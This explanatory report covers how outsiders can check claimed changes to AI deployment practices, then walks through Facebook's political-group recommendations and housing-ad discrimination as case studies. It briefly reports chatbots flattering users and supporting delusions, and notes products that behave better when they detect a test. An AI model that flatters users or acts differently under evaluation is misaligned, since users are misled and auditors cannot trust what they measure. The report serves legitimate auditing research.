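# Can outsiders verify that an AI developer really changed its deployment practices?

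## What a claimed change is, and what would show that it happened

AI developers often announce changes to their deployment practices, such as a new safeguard, tighter usage rules, or a promise that a model will handle some topic differently. The term "deployment practices" covers the model version on offer, the instructions and filters around it, the account settings, the usage rules and their enforcement, and the contracts with customers. Outsiders usually learn of a change from the company itself and have to decide whether to believe it. Journalists, campaign groups and academic researchers have tried to find out by running their own checks, first on social networks, a carmaker and a government, and later on AI developers.

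Suppose that a company announces, "Our chatbot no longer gives weight-loss plans to minors." The example is invented. Its one sentence can be true in four senses:

- *Announced* means only that the company published the sentence, perhaps with a matching line in its usage policy.
- *Implemented* means that someone at the company altered the product to bring the result about, for instance by adding a filter to the accounts of under-18s.
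- *Effective* means that minors who ask for weight-loss plans now fail to get them.
- *Lasting* means that they still fail to get them months later, after the company has replaced the model and rewritten the filter.

One of these can be true without the others. The company could install the filter and achieve little because its age-estimation software misclassifies most fifteen-year-olds as adults. Or minors might get no plans because the chatbot had always refused such requests, in which case nothing changed. A screenshot of the policy page shows a change only in the first sense. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates verification, which is confirming that a specific claim or commitment is true, from evaluation, which is any measurement or analysis of what a system or company does. Finding out whether the company installed the filter is verification, but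 finding out how well it works also requires evaluation.

Ambiguous wording can make a claimed change impossible to check. "Minors" might mean everyone under 18, or only users whose account birth date makes them under 18. A daily calorie target may or may not count as a "plan". In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 public claims by 12 model creators and found that an outsider could validate only 21% of them from the information released alongside each claim. The main causes of failure were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure and lack of access to the setting in which the company had run its tests. The other 79% may well be true, but readers can't tell from the released information.

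### The layers of a deployed service

A chatbot is several systems that run in sequence. When a user types a question, the service first looks up the account's stated age, subscription, settings and any experimental group the company has assigned it to. The service then puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer, ahead of the user's message. Separate models called classifiers may label or block content in the question before it reaches the main model, and in the answer before it reaches the user. The main model produces the answer using its weights, which are numbers set during training. The developer also has a written usage policy, people and tools that enforce it, and contracts with business customers. The company in the example could make a change at any of these layers.

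| Layer | What the company could do there | What a member of the public can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Retrain the model to refuse | Only the answers, unless the developer publishes the weights |
| System prompt | Add an instruction about minors and dieting | The text, where the developer publishes it; otherwise only its effect on answers |
| Classifiers | Block weight-loss requests from minors' accounts | Refusals and warnings, seldom their cause |
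| Account settings | Switch on a restricted mode for under-18s | The settings of one's own account, but no hidden labels such as an estimated age |
| Written usage policy | Forbid the use | The full text, and older versions if someone archived them |
| Enforcement | Suspend accounts that break the rule | One's own suspension, and any totals that the company releases |
| Contracts | Oblige business customers to apply the same limit | Very little, unless one of the parties or a court releases the text |

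Only the written policy is fully public. The system prompt is partly public. On its *System prompts* page, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt for its Claude apps, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats run on versions that it does not publish. A reader who found a new sentence about minors on that page would learn something about how Anthropic implements its policy, but not how many conversations the sentence governs. Sometimes the public cannot use a product at all. According to its *Claude Platform release notes*, Anthropic launched two models with the same capabilities on November 9, 2026: Claude Fable 5.2, and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it offers only to organisations that it has verified. A reporter with an ordinary account can test Fable but not Mythos.

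Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, divided the path from question to answer into nine stages and examined whether they could control each one. They could hold constant the wording of the question, the subscription tier, the visible settings and the chat history. They could also switch off most tools, such as web search, and experiment with leaked or published copies of system prompts. They could not see the exact model version, any hidden routing of requests between versions, A/B groups (sets of users to whom a company shows different variants of a product), or any filtering that happened before the answer reached the screen.

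An outsider therefore sees only the combined result of all the layers. If the invented chatbot starts to refuse, a tester can document the refusals but cannot tell whether they come from a retrained model, a new instruction or a new filter. Outsiders can thus often test whether a change is "effective" more easily than whether it was "implemented", even though the latter sounds like the more modest claim. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) adds that most audits examine either the bare model or the finished application, and so overlook the components in between. Many safeguards of the kind that companies announce are among those components.

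### Comparing before with after

A change is a difference between two points in time, so showing one requires a baseline, which is a measurement made before the claimed change. In a before-and-after test, the investigator runs the same test before and after the date of the change and holds as much else constant as possible. Outsiders often lack a baseline because they first hear of a change on the day it takes effect. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) describes a project that avoids this problem by repeatedly submitting the text of Wikipedia pages to AI services and charting on a public website how often each service flags each category of topic. A baseline therefore already exists when a company announces a new moderation rule.

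A baseline needs an exact date. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play a user who drifts into conspiracy theories or delusions over a 20-turn conversation, and graded the chatbot's responses. They compared their results from early October 2025 with an earlier project's from mid-August, which used the same 14 opening prompts and the same OpenAI model name. In August the GPT-5 model showed roughly ten times as much bad behaviour (flattery, escalation, support for the delusion) as good behaviour (pushback, referral to outside help). In October the ratio was roughly reversed. A tester who used the August figures as the baseline for a promise made in late September could have credited the promise with a change that happened weeks before it.

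That comparison ran through an API, the interface through which programs query a model. Researchers like APIs because a script can send thousands of questions cheaply and control the settings. But most of the public uses an app or a website, and the two routes often give different answers. Wang and colleagues sent identical questions by both routes to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between March and May 2026. Scores were 3.4 percentage points higher by API on average, and some gaps were far larger. In one test, the researchers gave the model two opposed versions of a personal dispute and counted how often it sided with the narrator both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in about 27% of cases by API and 56% in the app. When the researchers added approximate copies of the apps' system prompts to the API requests, the average size of the accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 to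 6.4 points.

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports a starker split for one version of xAI's Grok. Through the API, the model endorsed a pseudo-scientific claim with a steady score of 75, but on the web, under the same model name, its mean score was 5.5, with many answers at zero. Findings like these count against the claim in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) that repeated querying is guaranteed to give results faithful to how an AI system behaves in practice. The guarantee covers only the route the auditor queried, so a promise about an app has to be tested in the app.

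Investigators have two main tools for that. One is the test account, which an investigator sets up to see what a given kind of user would get, such as a new account with a fifteen-year-old's birth date. Academic auditors call these accounts "sock puppets", and *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) lists them among five established methods for auditing algorithms. Their great advantage is that the investigator can control the test conditions. Wang and colleagues, for example, gave all their accounts with a given provider the same visible settings, opened a fresh browser profile for each trial and asked every question five times.

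The drawback is that a fresh account doesn't resemble any real teenager's. *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), an audit of whether YouTube had carried out its announced policy on election misinformation, objects that test accounts have artificial histories much simpler than those of real users. The study instead recruited a panel, which is a group of real users who agree to share what a service shows them. In the weight-loss example, a panel of teenagers would include those whom the company had mistaken for adults, a problem that a test account with an honest birth date might never reveal. Panels cost more to recruit, and they give up experimental control, as *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) points out. If two teenagers get different answers, any difference between their accounts could be the cause.

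### Why a failure is easier to prove than a success

The invented company said that its chatbot "no longer" gives weight-loss plans to minors. One properly documented plan given to a minor after the announcement is enough to refute that claim, but no number of clean tests can prove it. A chatbot that breaks the rule once in every thousand conversations will get through a test of 500 conversations with no violations about 60% of the time. The test also covers only the phrasings, languages and conversation lengths that the tester thought to try. A clean result therefore supports at most a statement such as "we found no violation in 500 attempts of this kind".

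The counterexample disproves the claim only if the account belongs to a minor in the sense the company meant, the promise covers the product in question, and the change has already reached that account, since companies often release changes in stages. If the company had said only that its chatbot gives *fewer* such plans, one bad answer wouldn't disprove the claim, and a tester would have to compare rates. Kirgis and colleagues found that in the ChatGPT app GPT-5 showed about a third as much bad behaviour per turn as its predecessor GPT-4o, yet still averaged nearly one instance of flattery per turn. On those figures, OpenAI could truthfully claim to have reduced the behaviour but not to have ended it.

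A checker can raise a false alarm, concluding that a company broke a promise it kept, or make a miss, concluding that the company kept a promise it broke. Testing by the wrong route can cause either error. In the Kirgis experiments, GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour through the API as in the app, so using the API to check a promise about the app would have risked a false alarm. GPT-5 behaved somewhat better through the API than in the app, so the same test would have risked a miss. A tester could understandably have made this mistake, because OpenAI's documentation presented those API models as the means of studying how the app behaves. Chance can also cause either error in a small sample, and a product designed to behave better when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's diesel cars were, causes misses.

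Brundage and colleagues warn that even a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the model or the software around it changes.

### Who counts as an outsider

An outsider here is anyone who checks a company's claim without working for the company. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) sorts auditors by what they can see. Ordinary users, academic researchers and civil society groups have black-box access, so they can put questions to a system and read the answers, as a reporter with a free account could. Trusted third-party auditors get a partial view of documents and test procedures, and regulators may get more. Reviewers with negotiated access to a developer's staff and internal systems have the deepest access. Examples are the METR team in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and the four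 organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes two deeper kinds of access. White-box access lets an auditor observe a system's inner workings without restriction. Outside-the-box access gives the auditor information about the system's context. For the weight-loss promise, an internal record of when engineers switched the filter on would be outside-the-box evidence. It would largely settle whether the company implemented the change, but it would not show what teenagers receive. Vadlamani and colleagues similarly note that internal teams have the deepest technical access but may never see behaviour that appears only in everyday use.

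Even with deeper access, an auditor must still rely to some extent on the company's honesty. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged that the top two were not yet feasible.

Whoever does the checking, a reader needs five things to judge the result. The first is the company's claim, in its exact words and with a date. The second is what the checkers observed, including the route and kind of account they used, and the third is what they could not see. The fourth is the company's reply, which may show that the alarm was false or may fail to answer the evidence. The fifth is what happened afterward, since a company can fix a fault that a check exposed, or let a working safeguard lapse once people stop paying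 attention.

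## Facebook's promise to stop recommending political groups, 2020–2021

Facebook recommends groups for its users to join, where members post about a shared interest. In May 2020 The Wall Street Journal reported that a Facebook researcher had found that the company's recommendation tools accounted for 64% of all joins to extremist groups. On October 28, 2020, six days before the US presidential election, Senator Ed Markey asked Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, whether the company would stop recommending groups until officials had certified the result. Zuckerberg replied under oath that it had already stopped doing so for "all political content or social issue groups".

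The word "all" made this a strong claim, but it was also vague. According to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Quietly Suspended Political Group Recommendations Ahead Of The US Presidential Election*, the company had not publicly announced the measure. A spokesperson confirmed it and called it temporary, but declined to say when it had begun or would end. It covered only automatic suggestions. Group administrators could still suggest political groups to their members, and Facebook's search tool still listed them. After the election, Zuckerberg told another Senate committee in writing that "we filtered civic groups out of recommendations", using Facebook's term for political groups. The company repeated the claim in blog posts on January 6, 2021, the day a crowd stormed the US Capitol, and on January 11.

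On January 19 The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology companies, reported that the recommendations had never stopped. Its article *Facebook Said It Would Stop Pushing Users to Join Partisan Political Groups* (2021) drew on data from more than 1,900 Facebook users. Of the 100 groups that Facebook recommended to them most often in December, 12 were political. Among users who had voted for Donald Trump, political groups made up nearly a quarter of the top 100 and half of the top ten. Among Joe Biden's voters they made up 15 of the top 100, and the 115 users who had not voted received none. Facebook had recommended one group, "Candace Owens for POTUS, 2024", to 19% of the Trump voters. On December 30 the group's administrator had posted an event in it called "#StormTheCapitol". Facebook continued to recommend political groups in January, even after the second blog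 post.

### The Citizen Browser panel

An outsider can test a rule about advertising by buying an ad, but only the person who receives a group recommendation can see it, and Facebook published no data on these recommendations. The Markup therefore spent ten months setting up Citizen Browser, a paid panel of Facebook users across the United States who let an app copy what Facebook showed them.

The Markup's *How We Built a Facebook Inspector* (2021) describes the method. A survey firm recruited adults who used Facebook on a desktop or laptop computer. Each panelist answered questions about age, race, education, location and voting, installed the app, and signed in to Facebook through a browser that the app controlled. One to three times a day, the app opened four Facebook pages in that browser, including the page of suggested groups, and saved their contents. Software removed names, photos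 and comments before any reporter saw the data. The app opened these pages whether or not the panelist would have, so the data show what Facebook offered each account, not what its owner looked at.

About 95% of the people the firm approached did not join, many of them because they distrusted the software. Those who did join were older and better educated than the population. In December 2020, 61% of the panel had voted for Biden and 28% for Trump, compared with 51% and 47% of the electorate. Hispanic and Latino people made up 6% of the panel and 16% of the country. Panelists also dropped out and the firm replaced them, so the panel's size varies between rounds of findings.

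This skew had little effect on the main finding, because Zuckerberg's claim covered all political groups and a handful of clear cases was enough to refute it, even from an unrepresentative panel. The skew matters more for estimates of scale. The panel had too few Trump voters, who received the most political recommendations, which suggests that 12 in 100 was an underestimate, at least on that count. Technical faults would mostly have lowered the figure too, since Facebook often changed its page designs and the software could miss recommendations in an unfamiliar layout.

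The lack of a baseline was a more serious gap. The panel started sending data in late November 2020, about a month after Zuckerberg's testimony, so The Markup could tell from the December figures that political recommendations had not stopped, but not whether they had fallen. Facebook might have removed most of them in October and still fallen short of its promise.

For *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation*, Couto and Garimella built a different kind of panel, asking more than 1,200 Americans to share records of their interactions with public groups and pages. That design is suited to studying what people read, but it would not have caught an unwanted recommendation that the user ignored. Panels also depend partly on the platform tolerating them. Before the 2020 election, Facebook demanded that New York University end a similar project that collected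 political ads.

### Which groups were political?

Facebook had not said how it would decide which groups were political. The Markup's reporters read each group's name, description and rules, and its recent posts where they had access, looking for mentions of politicians, political commentators, movements, parties or ideologies. Facebook let administrators tag their groups as political, but of the groups the reporters identified as political, only "Dan Crenshaw for POTUS 2024" had the tag.

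Sorting groups by hand into political and non-political will always leave doubtful cases. The administrators of the Candace Owens group agreed that it was political, but the administrator of a fan group for Rudy Giuliani, Trump's lawyer, disagreed that hers was, saying she was "not for either side". The 12 groups classed as political in the overall top 100 included fan groups for a television comedy programme, *Last Week Tonight with John Oliver*, and for the government scientist Anthony Fauci. The Markup's published list does not mark "Friends of Sidney Powell" as political, although Powell, a lawyer, had gone to court to overturn the election result.

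Facebook's claim doesn't hold up even without the doubtful cases. Excluding the two fan groups and a third group devoted to jokes about Trump leaves nine groups, including "Joe BIDEN POTUS 46 Official" and two that promoted Owens for president in 2024. It is hard to think of a definition of "political" that would leave those out.

### The repair and the recheck

Facebook did not dispute any of this in its first reply to The Markup. A spokesperson said that the company had a clear policy against such recommendations and was investigating why they had occurred. Markey wrote to Zuckerberg on January 26 to demand an explanation. On a call with investors the next day (transcribed in Rev's *Facebook FB Q4 2020 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2021), Zuckerberg said that Facebook now planned to keep political groups out of recommendations for the long term and to extend the policy worldwide. He also repeated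 that Facebook had stopped recommending them in the US before the election, although The Markup had published evidence to the contrary eight days earlier.

The same panel later showed political recommendations falling steeply after January 19 and virtually stopping on January 29, according to The Markup's *Facebook Says “Technical Issues” Were the Cause of Broken Promise to Congress*. Public membership counts are consistent with this. The "Kayleigh McEnany Fan Club", named after Trump's press secretary, gained about 440 members a day while Facebook recommended it and about 300 a day afterward. This is weaker evidence, because Trump left office on January 20 and interest in the group might have waned anyway.

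In June, The Markup followed up with *After Repeatedly Promising Not to, Facebook Keeps Recommending Political Groups*, which covers February 1 to June 1. The panel had 2,315 members in that period, and Facebook recommended more than 460,000 different groups to them. Because that was too many to read by hand, the reporters searched the groups' names for those of the president, the vice president, every serving member of Congress, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and for the words "Democrat" and "Republican". They then removed false matches, such as groups for the singer Al Green, who shares a name with a congressman. Facebook had recommended at least one political group to just under a third of the panelists. But when the reporters checked the 100 most recommended groups by hand, as they had in January, they found only one political group, down from 12.

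| Period | Groups that the reporters counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | The 100 most recommended, checked by hand | 12 political |
| January 29 to February 10, 2021 | Political groups shown to at least three panelists | Virtually none |
| February 1 to June 1, 2021 | The 100 most recommended, checked by hand | 1 political |
| February 1 to June 1, 2021 | All 460,000 or more, searched by keyword | Just under a third of panelists shown at least one |

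The only like-for-like comparison in the table is 12 against 1, which supports a large and fairly durable improvement. The relapse is harder to measure because The Markup changed how it counted. In February it ignored any group that fewer than three panelists had received, whereas in June it counted every group, and most of the groups it found had gone to a single panelist. Some of the recommendations that seemed to return in the spring may therefore have been present in early February, below the threshold. Not all of them were, because Facebook recommended groups with names such as "Joe Biden Is Not My President" to 14 panelists in March and April, and at least three of them received the same group, which would have met the February threshold.

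### A third of the users, or 0.2% of the groups

In response to the June findings, a Facebook spokesperson said that more than 75% of the groups The Markup had flagged were "only recommended to one single person". Facebook also said that, even if it should not have recommended any of the flagged groups, they made up just 0.2% of all the groups it had recommended to the panel.

The figures of one third and 0.2% can both be correct because they measure different things. The Markup's figure is the share of panelists who received at least one political group, while Facebook's is the share of groups that were political. Of 460,000 groups, 0.2% is about 900. Divided among 2,315 panelists, 460,000 groups is about 200 per person. If one group in 500 is political, someone who receives 200 groups picked at random has roughly a one-in-three chance of getting at least one political group. Facebook doesn't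 pick at random, so this is only a rough model, but it shows how a tiny share of the groups can reach a large share of the people.

The "one single person" figure refers to one person on a panel of 2,315, so it doesn't show that hardly anyone received these recommendations. If the panel were representative, a group that reached one panelist would have reached about 430 of every million Facebook users, though a single panelist is far too small a sample to support that estimate for any particular group. The 0.2% is a minimum, because the keyword search missed any political group without a listed name or party in its title.

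Facebook had promised to stop recommending political groups, so by that standard the 900 groups are a failure, whatever denominator is used. If it had promised only to make such recommendations rare, the 0.2% and the fall from 12 to 1 would be decent evidence that it had succeeded. Julia Angwin, The Markup's editor-in-chief, wrote in its *Inside The Facebook Papers* (2021) that the dispute came down to how many people such failures harm and whether society will accept that error rate. Impressions, the number of times users actually saw a political recommendation, would be a better measure for answering her, but only Facebook could count them.

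### The leaked records

Facebook had counted some of them. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former member of the company's Civic Integrity team, gave Congress a large collection of internal documents, and The Markup obtained the ones about its own January story. Outsiders who check a company's claim rarely get to compare their result with the company's private records. The index in *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, which Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues compiled for the news site Gizmodo, includes two documents that appear from their titles to be these incident reports, so other people can now read them too.

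The records confirmed the finding. On the day the story ran, a Facebook team began investigating what employees called the "leakage" and escalated it to be "reviewed by Mark". The investigation was not wholly independent of The Markup's article, which had prompted it, but the employees used the company's own logs, not the panel. They identified two main causes.

One problem was a delay. Facebook updated its list of political groups continuously, but its recommendation systems used copies of the list stored on servers and users' devices, and some copies refreshed only every 24 to 48 hours. Facebook could therefore keep recommending a group for another day or two after labelling it political.

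The other problem was how the filter defined a political group. According to an employee's summary, it judged a group by the content that members had posted or viewed there in the previous seven days. If a politician's fan club spent a week on birthday greetings, the filter would stop treating it as political, and Facebook could recommend it again. When the members returned to politics, the filter would put the club back on the list, but stored copies of the list took up to two days to update, and the recommendations would continue in the meantime. The employees measured 12% turnover ("churn") in the list, which accounted for almost 90% of the impressions on political groups that they counted during the investigation.

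The 90% figure also has a denominator problem, because Facebook presumably counted impressions only for groups that its filter had labelled political at some point. A political group that the filter never recognised would be missing from the total. A reporter reading the group's name would spot it at once, so the outside check could find groups that the internal one probably could not.

The panel data could not establish why recommendations changed, and The Markup had said from the start that it could not determine why Facebook showed anyone a particular item. The article prompted the repair before Senator Markey sent his letter. Facebook's internal log shows that an employee declared the problem "mitigated" on January 25, the day before the letter. An outsider could easily have credited the letter, because political recommendations virtually stopped three days after it and Markey commended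 Facebook for "finally heeding my calls". The employee's declaration was slightly premature, since the panel data show recommendations for a few presidential fan clubs continuing until January 28.

The records also show that Facebook had built a filter and switched it on. Zuckerberg's written statement that "we filtered civic groups" accurately described what engineers had done, but his spoken claim that the recommendations had stopped was false. In terms of the four senses of a claimed change, Facebook had implemented the measure, but it was not effective. Using the panel alone, nobody could have told whether Facebook had an ineffective filter or had done nothing.

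The records that The Markup describes don't show whether anyone at Facebook meant the filter to miss political groups. In its February 10 letter to Markey, Facebook blamed "technical issues in the designation and filtering process", which is consistent with the delay. But the seven-day window was a decision about what to count as political. Jane Lytvynenko, a researcher at Harvard's Shorenstein Center, suggested to The Markup that the company may have wanted to avoid labeling too many groups as political. A Facebook spokesman said in February that the company considered a group's title and description as well as its content, which is hard to reconcile with the employee's summary unless the summary was incomplete or the method had since changed. The Markup does not report whether Facebook kept the seven-day window after January. If it did, the filter would have continued to miss political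 groups in the spring.

In February 2023 the company, by then renamed Meta, answered written questions from the Senate about its groups. It said that it had temporarily stopped recommending political groups in 2020 and had announced early in 2021 that it would keep the policy and extend it worldwide (Meta, 2023). It did not mention the failure in January 2021 or the recheck that June, which was by then 20 months old, and it gave no figures on whether the policy was working. Its statement about 2021 is accurate but covers only what Facebook announced.

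## Discriminatory housing ads on Facebook, 2016–2026

Anyone can buy an ad on Facebook, so an outsider can check a promise about ads without recruiting a panel of users. In October 2016, two reporters at ProPublica, an American non-profit newsroom, bought one through Facebook's advertising portal, which let buyers choose which users would see an ad. They placed it in the portal's housing categories, aimed it at people looking for a home, and excluded anyone with an "affinity" for African American, Asian American or Hispanic people. Facebook, which did not ask users their race, assigned these affinities based on the pages and posts they had liked. According to ProPublica's *Facebook lets advertisers exclude users by race*, Facebook approved the ad in 15 minutes.

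The Fair Housing Act of 1968 makes it illegal to publish an ad for the sale or rental of a home that indicates a preference based on race, religion, sex, disability, family status or national origin. ProPublica later clarified that the ad it bought in Facebook's housing categories was not for housing itself. The purchase showed that Facebook's tools let a housing advertiser exclude people by race, but the ad was not a clear example of an illegal one.

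Facebook responded in November 2016 by promising changes that would help it enforce its existing ban on discriminatory ads (Egan, *Improving Enforcement and Promoting Diversity*, 2016). A second post with the same title set out two rules in February 2017 (Facebook, 2017). Facebook would reject any ad it identified as offering housing, employment or credit if the buyer had included or excluded people by racial affinity. If such an ad used any other audience category, the buyer would have to certify that it complied with anti-discrimination law. An outsider could test both rules by trying to break them.

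### Buying the ad again

In November 2017 ProPublica's reporters bought an ad with exactly the same targeting as their 2016 baseline purchase, this time for a fictional New York apartment. The only differences they found in the ad portal were that "Ethnic Affinity" had become "Multicultural Affinity" and had moved from the "Demographics" menu to "Behaviors". Facebook approved the ad within minutes.

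The reporters then bought more rental ads, each hidden from a different group that the law protects. The excluded groups included African Americans, Jews, Christians, gay men, Spanish speakers, expatriates from Argentina, "soccer moms", mothers of high-school children, and people interested in wheelchair ramps or American Sign Language. One ad went only to Brooklyn postcodes where most residents were white. ProPublica put the number of ads at "dozens", but its companion article, *Why we had to buy racist, sexist, xenophobic, ableist and otherwise awful Facebook ads*, put it at "more than a dozen". Facebook approved every ad within three minutes, except the one that excluded people interested in Islam, which it approved after 22 minutes. The reporters never saw a certification screen.

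Ami Vora, a vice president of product management at Facebook, conceded that this was "a failure in our enforcement" and blamed a technical fault that had kept the ads from triggering the extra review. Vora added that the system had "successfully flagged millions of ads", but that figure is hard to interpret because Facebook did not say how many ads the system missed.

The result of the test purchase was hard to deny because the reporters controlled the input. They knew which groups they had excluded and that the ad was for a rental, so nobody could dispute whether the example belonged in the category, as people did with some of The Markup's political groups. The result was also unambiguous, because Facebook either approved the ad or did not. Victims of this kind of discrimination cannot report it themselves, because they never see the ad and don't know it exists.

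A test purchase is also a deception, and ProPublica's rules generally forbid reporters to impersonate anyone. Its editor-in-chief, Stephen Engelberg, judged that the public interest outweighed the objection. The reporters cancelled each ad as soon as Facebook approved it, so anyone looking for housing was unlikely to see it. Cancelling did not affect the test, because the reporters only needed to learn whether Facebook would approve the ads.

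The purchases could not show how often the system failed. If Facebook had been catching even half of such ads, and each ad had an independent chance of being caught, a dozen would all have got through only about once in 4,000 attempts. But a single fault in how the software recognised rental ads could have let them all through, even if the software worked properly on ads for jobs and loans.

After the November test, Facebook removed the option instead of trying to catch advertisers who misused it. Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, told the Congressional Black Caucus that the company was disabling exclusion by multicultural affinity, according to Fortune's *Facebook suspends ad targeting that allows for discrimination* (2017). Facebook's *Removed Exclusion Targeting of Multicultural Affinity Segments for Ads* (2017) dates the removal to December 1.

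The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group, and its local members then copied the method, setting up fake housing companies and buying ads over several months, the last on February 23, 2018. ProPublica (2018) reported that they could no longer exclude people by race, but they could exclude "trendy moms", people interested in a disabled parking permit, and people interested in Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network. They sued Facebook in March. When ProPublica bought its own ads a couple of weeks after the group did, most of its purchases did bring up certification screens, but it too could exclude people interested in Telemundo. The Alliance's lawyer said there were too many possible reasons for the difference in screens to guess at one. Facebook said the lawsuit had no merit.

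Facebook and the Alliance settled in March 2019. Under the settlement, Facebook removed from housing ads every targeting option that described a protected group or seemed related to one, according to the US Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022). The change took effect in December 2019. Facebook had already begun requiring certification for all housing ads in October 2018, 20 months after it first announced a certification rule.

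### Removing an option without changing the outcome

A reporter who searched the portal in 2020 for a way to exclude Black renters would have found none. But advertisers choose only who may see an ad, and Facebook's delivery software then selects which of those users see it. Each time a user is about to see an ad, the software holds an auction among the ads aimed at that user. Each ad's score is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will take the action the advertiser wants (such as a click), plus a measure of the ad's quality. If the software predicts more clicks on an apartment ad from white users than from Black users, the ad will score higher in auctions for white users and reach more of them, even when the landlord aimed it at everyone.

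Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, showed that Facebook's own delivery choices can skew who sees an ad. Their paper appeared in April 2019, weeks after the settlement and before its changes took effect, but removing targeting options would not have fixed the problem, because their ads already used deliberately inclusive targeting. To separate the platform's choices from the advertiser's, they bought ads in pairs with the same targeting, so the targeting could not explain any difference in who saw them. They found that both an ad's content and its budget contributed significantly to the skew.

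*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later experiment that indicates the size of the racial skew in ad delivery. The researchers uploaded lists with equal numbers of Black and white people and asked Facebook to show those people an ad for a hair product. They expected delivery to skew towards Black women. Under ordinary delivery, 60–65% of those who saw the ad were Black. Facebook doesn't report viewers' race, so the researchers built the lists to let them infer it from viewers' locations.

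The settlement also changed Lookalike Audiences, a tool that takes an advertiser's list of people, such as existing customers, and finds other users who resemble them. For housing ads, Facebook replaced it with a modified version, Special Ad Audiences. In *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) gave both tools the same source lists, some all Black and some all white. They then estimated how much the resulting audiences overlapped with much larger lists of Black and white people in North Carolina. When the source list was Black, the original tool's audience included an estimated 61% of the large Black list and 16% of the large white one. The replacement produced similar results, with perhaps slightly less bias. Because most of the people in these audiences probably lived outside North Carolina, the researchers called their results suggestive, not conclusive,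 about the audiences as a whole.

Facebook had agreed in the 2019 settlement to remove options and modify a tool, and it did both, so none of this means that it broke the agreement. The settlement was based on the assumption that discrimination came through the menus, and anyone who checked the menus would have found full compliance. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) acknowledges that the company's early efforts focused on targeting and that concern later moved to delivery.

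### A number to comply with

The US government had been pursuing its own complaint since August 2018, and on June 21, 2022 the Justice Department sued the company, by then called Meta. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* summarises the three practices at issue: targeting by protected traits, lookalike audiences, and the delivery software's selection of which users saw an ad. By then, outsiders had tested all three. Meta settled the same day without admitting liability. It paid $115,054, the maximum civil penalty, and agreed to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing.

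Meta also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to make the people who saw a housing ad more closely resemble the people who could have seen it. The US Department of Justice announced at the time that if the government found the new system inadequate, the agreement would end and the case would go to court. On January 9, 2023, the two sides told the judge that they had agreed on numerical targets. The same day, Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced that the system was running on US housing ads.

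The targets rest on a measure called variance. Take an ad for an apartment. Its *eligible audience* is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Meta weights each person by the number of ads they saw in that time, so heavy users count for more. Suppose that women account for 55% of those ad views and men for 45%. Now the apartment ad runs, and Meta displays it 1,000 times, 680 times to women and 320 times to men. The shares are 68% and 32%. Variance is half the sum of the gaps:

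½ × (|0.55 − 0.68| + |0.45 − 0.32|) = ½ × (0.13 + 0.13) = 0.13, or 13%

The formula includes a factor of one half because every misplaced display counts twice, once as a surplus for women and once as a shortfall for men. The result means that Meta would have to move 130 of the 1,000 displays from women to men to match the eligible audience. For race, the same formula covers four groups (Black, Hispanic, white and other). Meta has no record of users' race, so it estimates race from surnames and postcodes.

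While an ad runs, the VRS repeatedly measures the ad's variance and tries to reduce it by raising or lowering the advertiser's bid for particular users. In the example, moving 40 displays from women to men would lower the variance to 9%.

The settlement does not require every ad to reach a given figure. Its targets are for *coverage*, the share of housing ads whose variance is no higher than 10%, and the share no higher than 5%. The apartment ad at 9% would count towards the first but not the second. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) gives these results for May to August 2024:

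| Variance | Target, ads displayed 300 times or more | Result | Target, ads displayed over 1,000 times | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met all eight targets, by between 3.4 and 8.0 percentage points.

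No outsider could have produced that table, because it required the recent ad views of everyone eligible for each housing ad and an estimate of their race. ProPublica and the academics who followed had forced action by running a few ads of their own, but checking a claim about nearly all housing ads in the country required Meta's data and a definition that both sides had accepted.

### How much the reviewer could check

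Guidehouse, a consulting firm, was the independent reviewer that the settlement required. Meta proposed the firm, subject to the Justice Department's consent, and paid it. The agreement barred any firm that either side had already hired in the matter. Every four months, Meta had to send Guidehouse a compliance report with the data needed to verify it. Disputes over what data was needed could go to the judge, as could a failure to meet the targets in two consecutive periods. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* called this arrangement the first court oversight of Meta's ad targeting and delivery.

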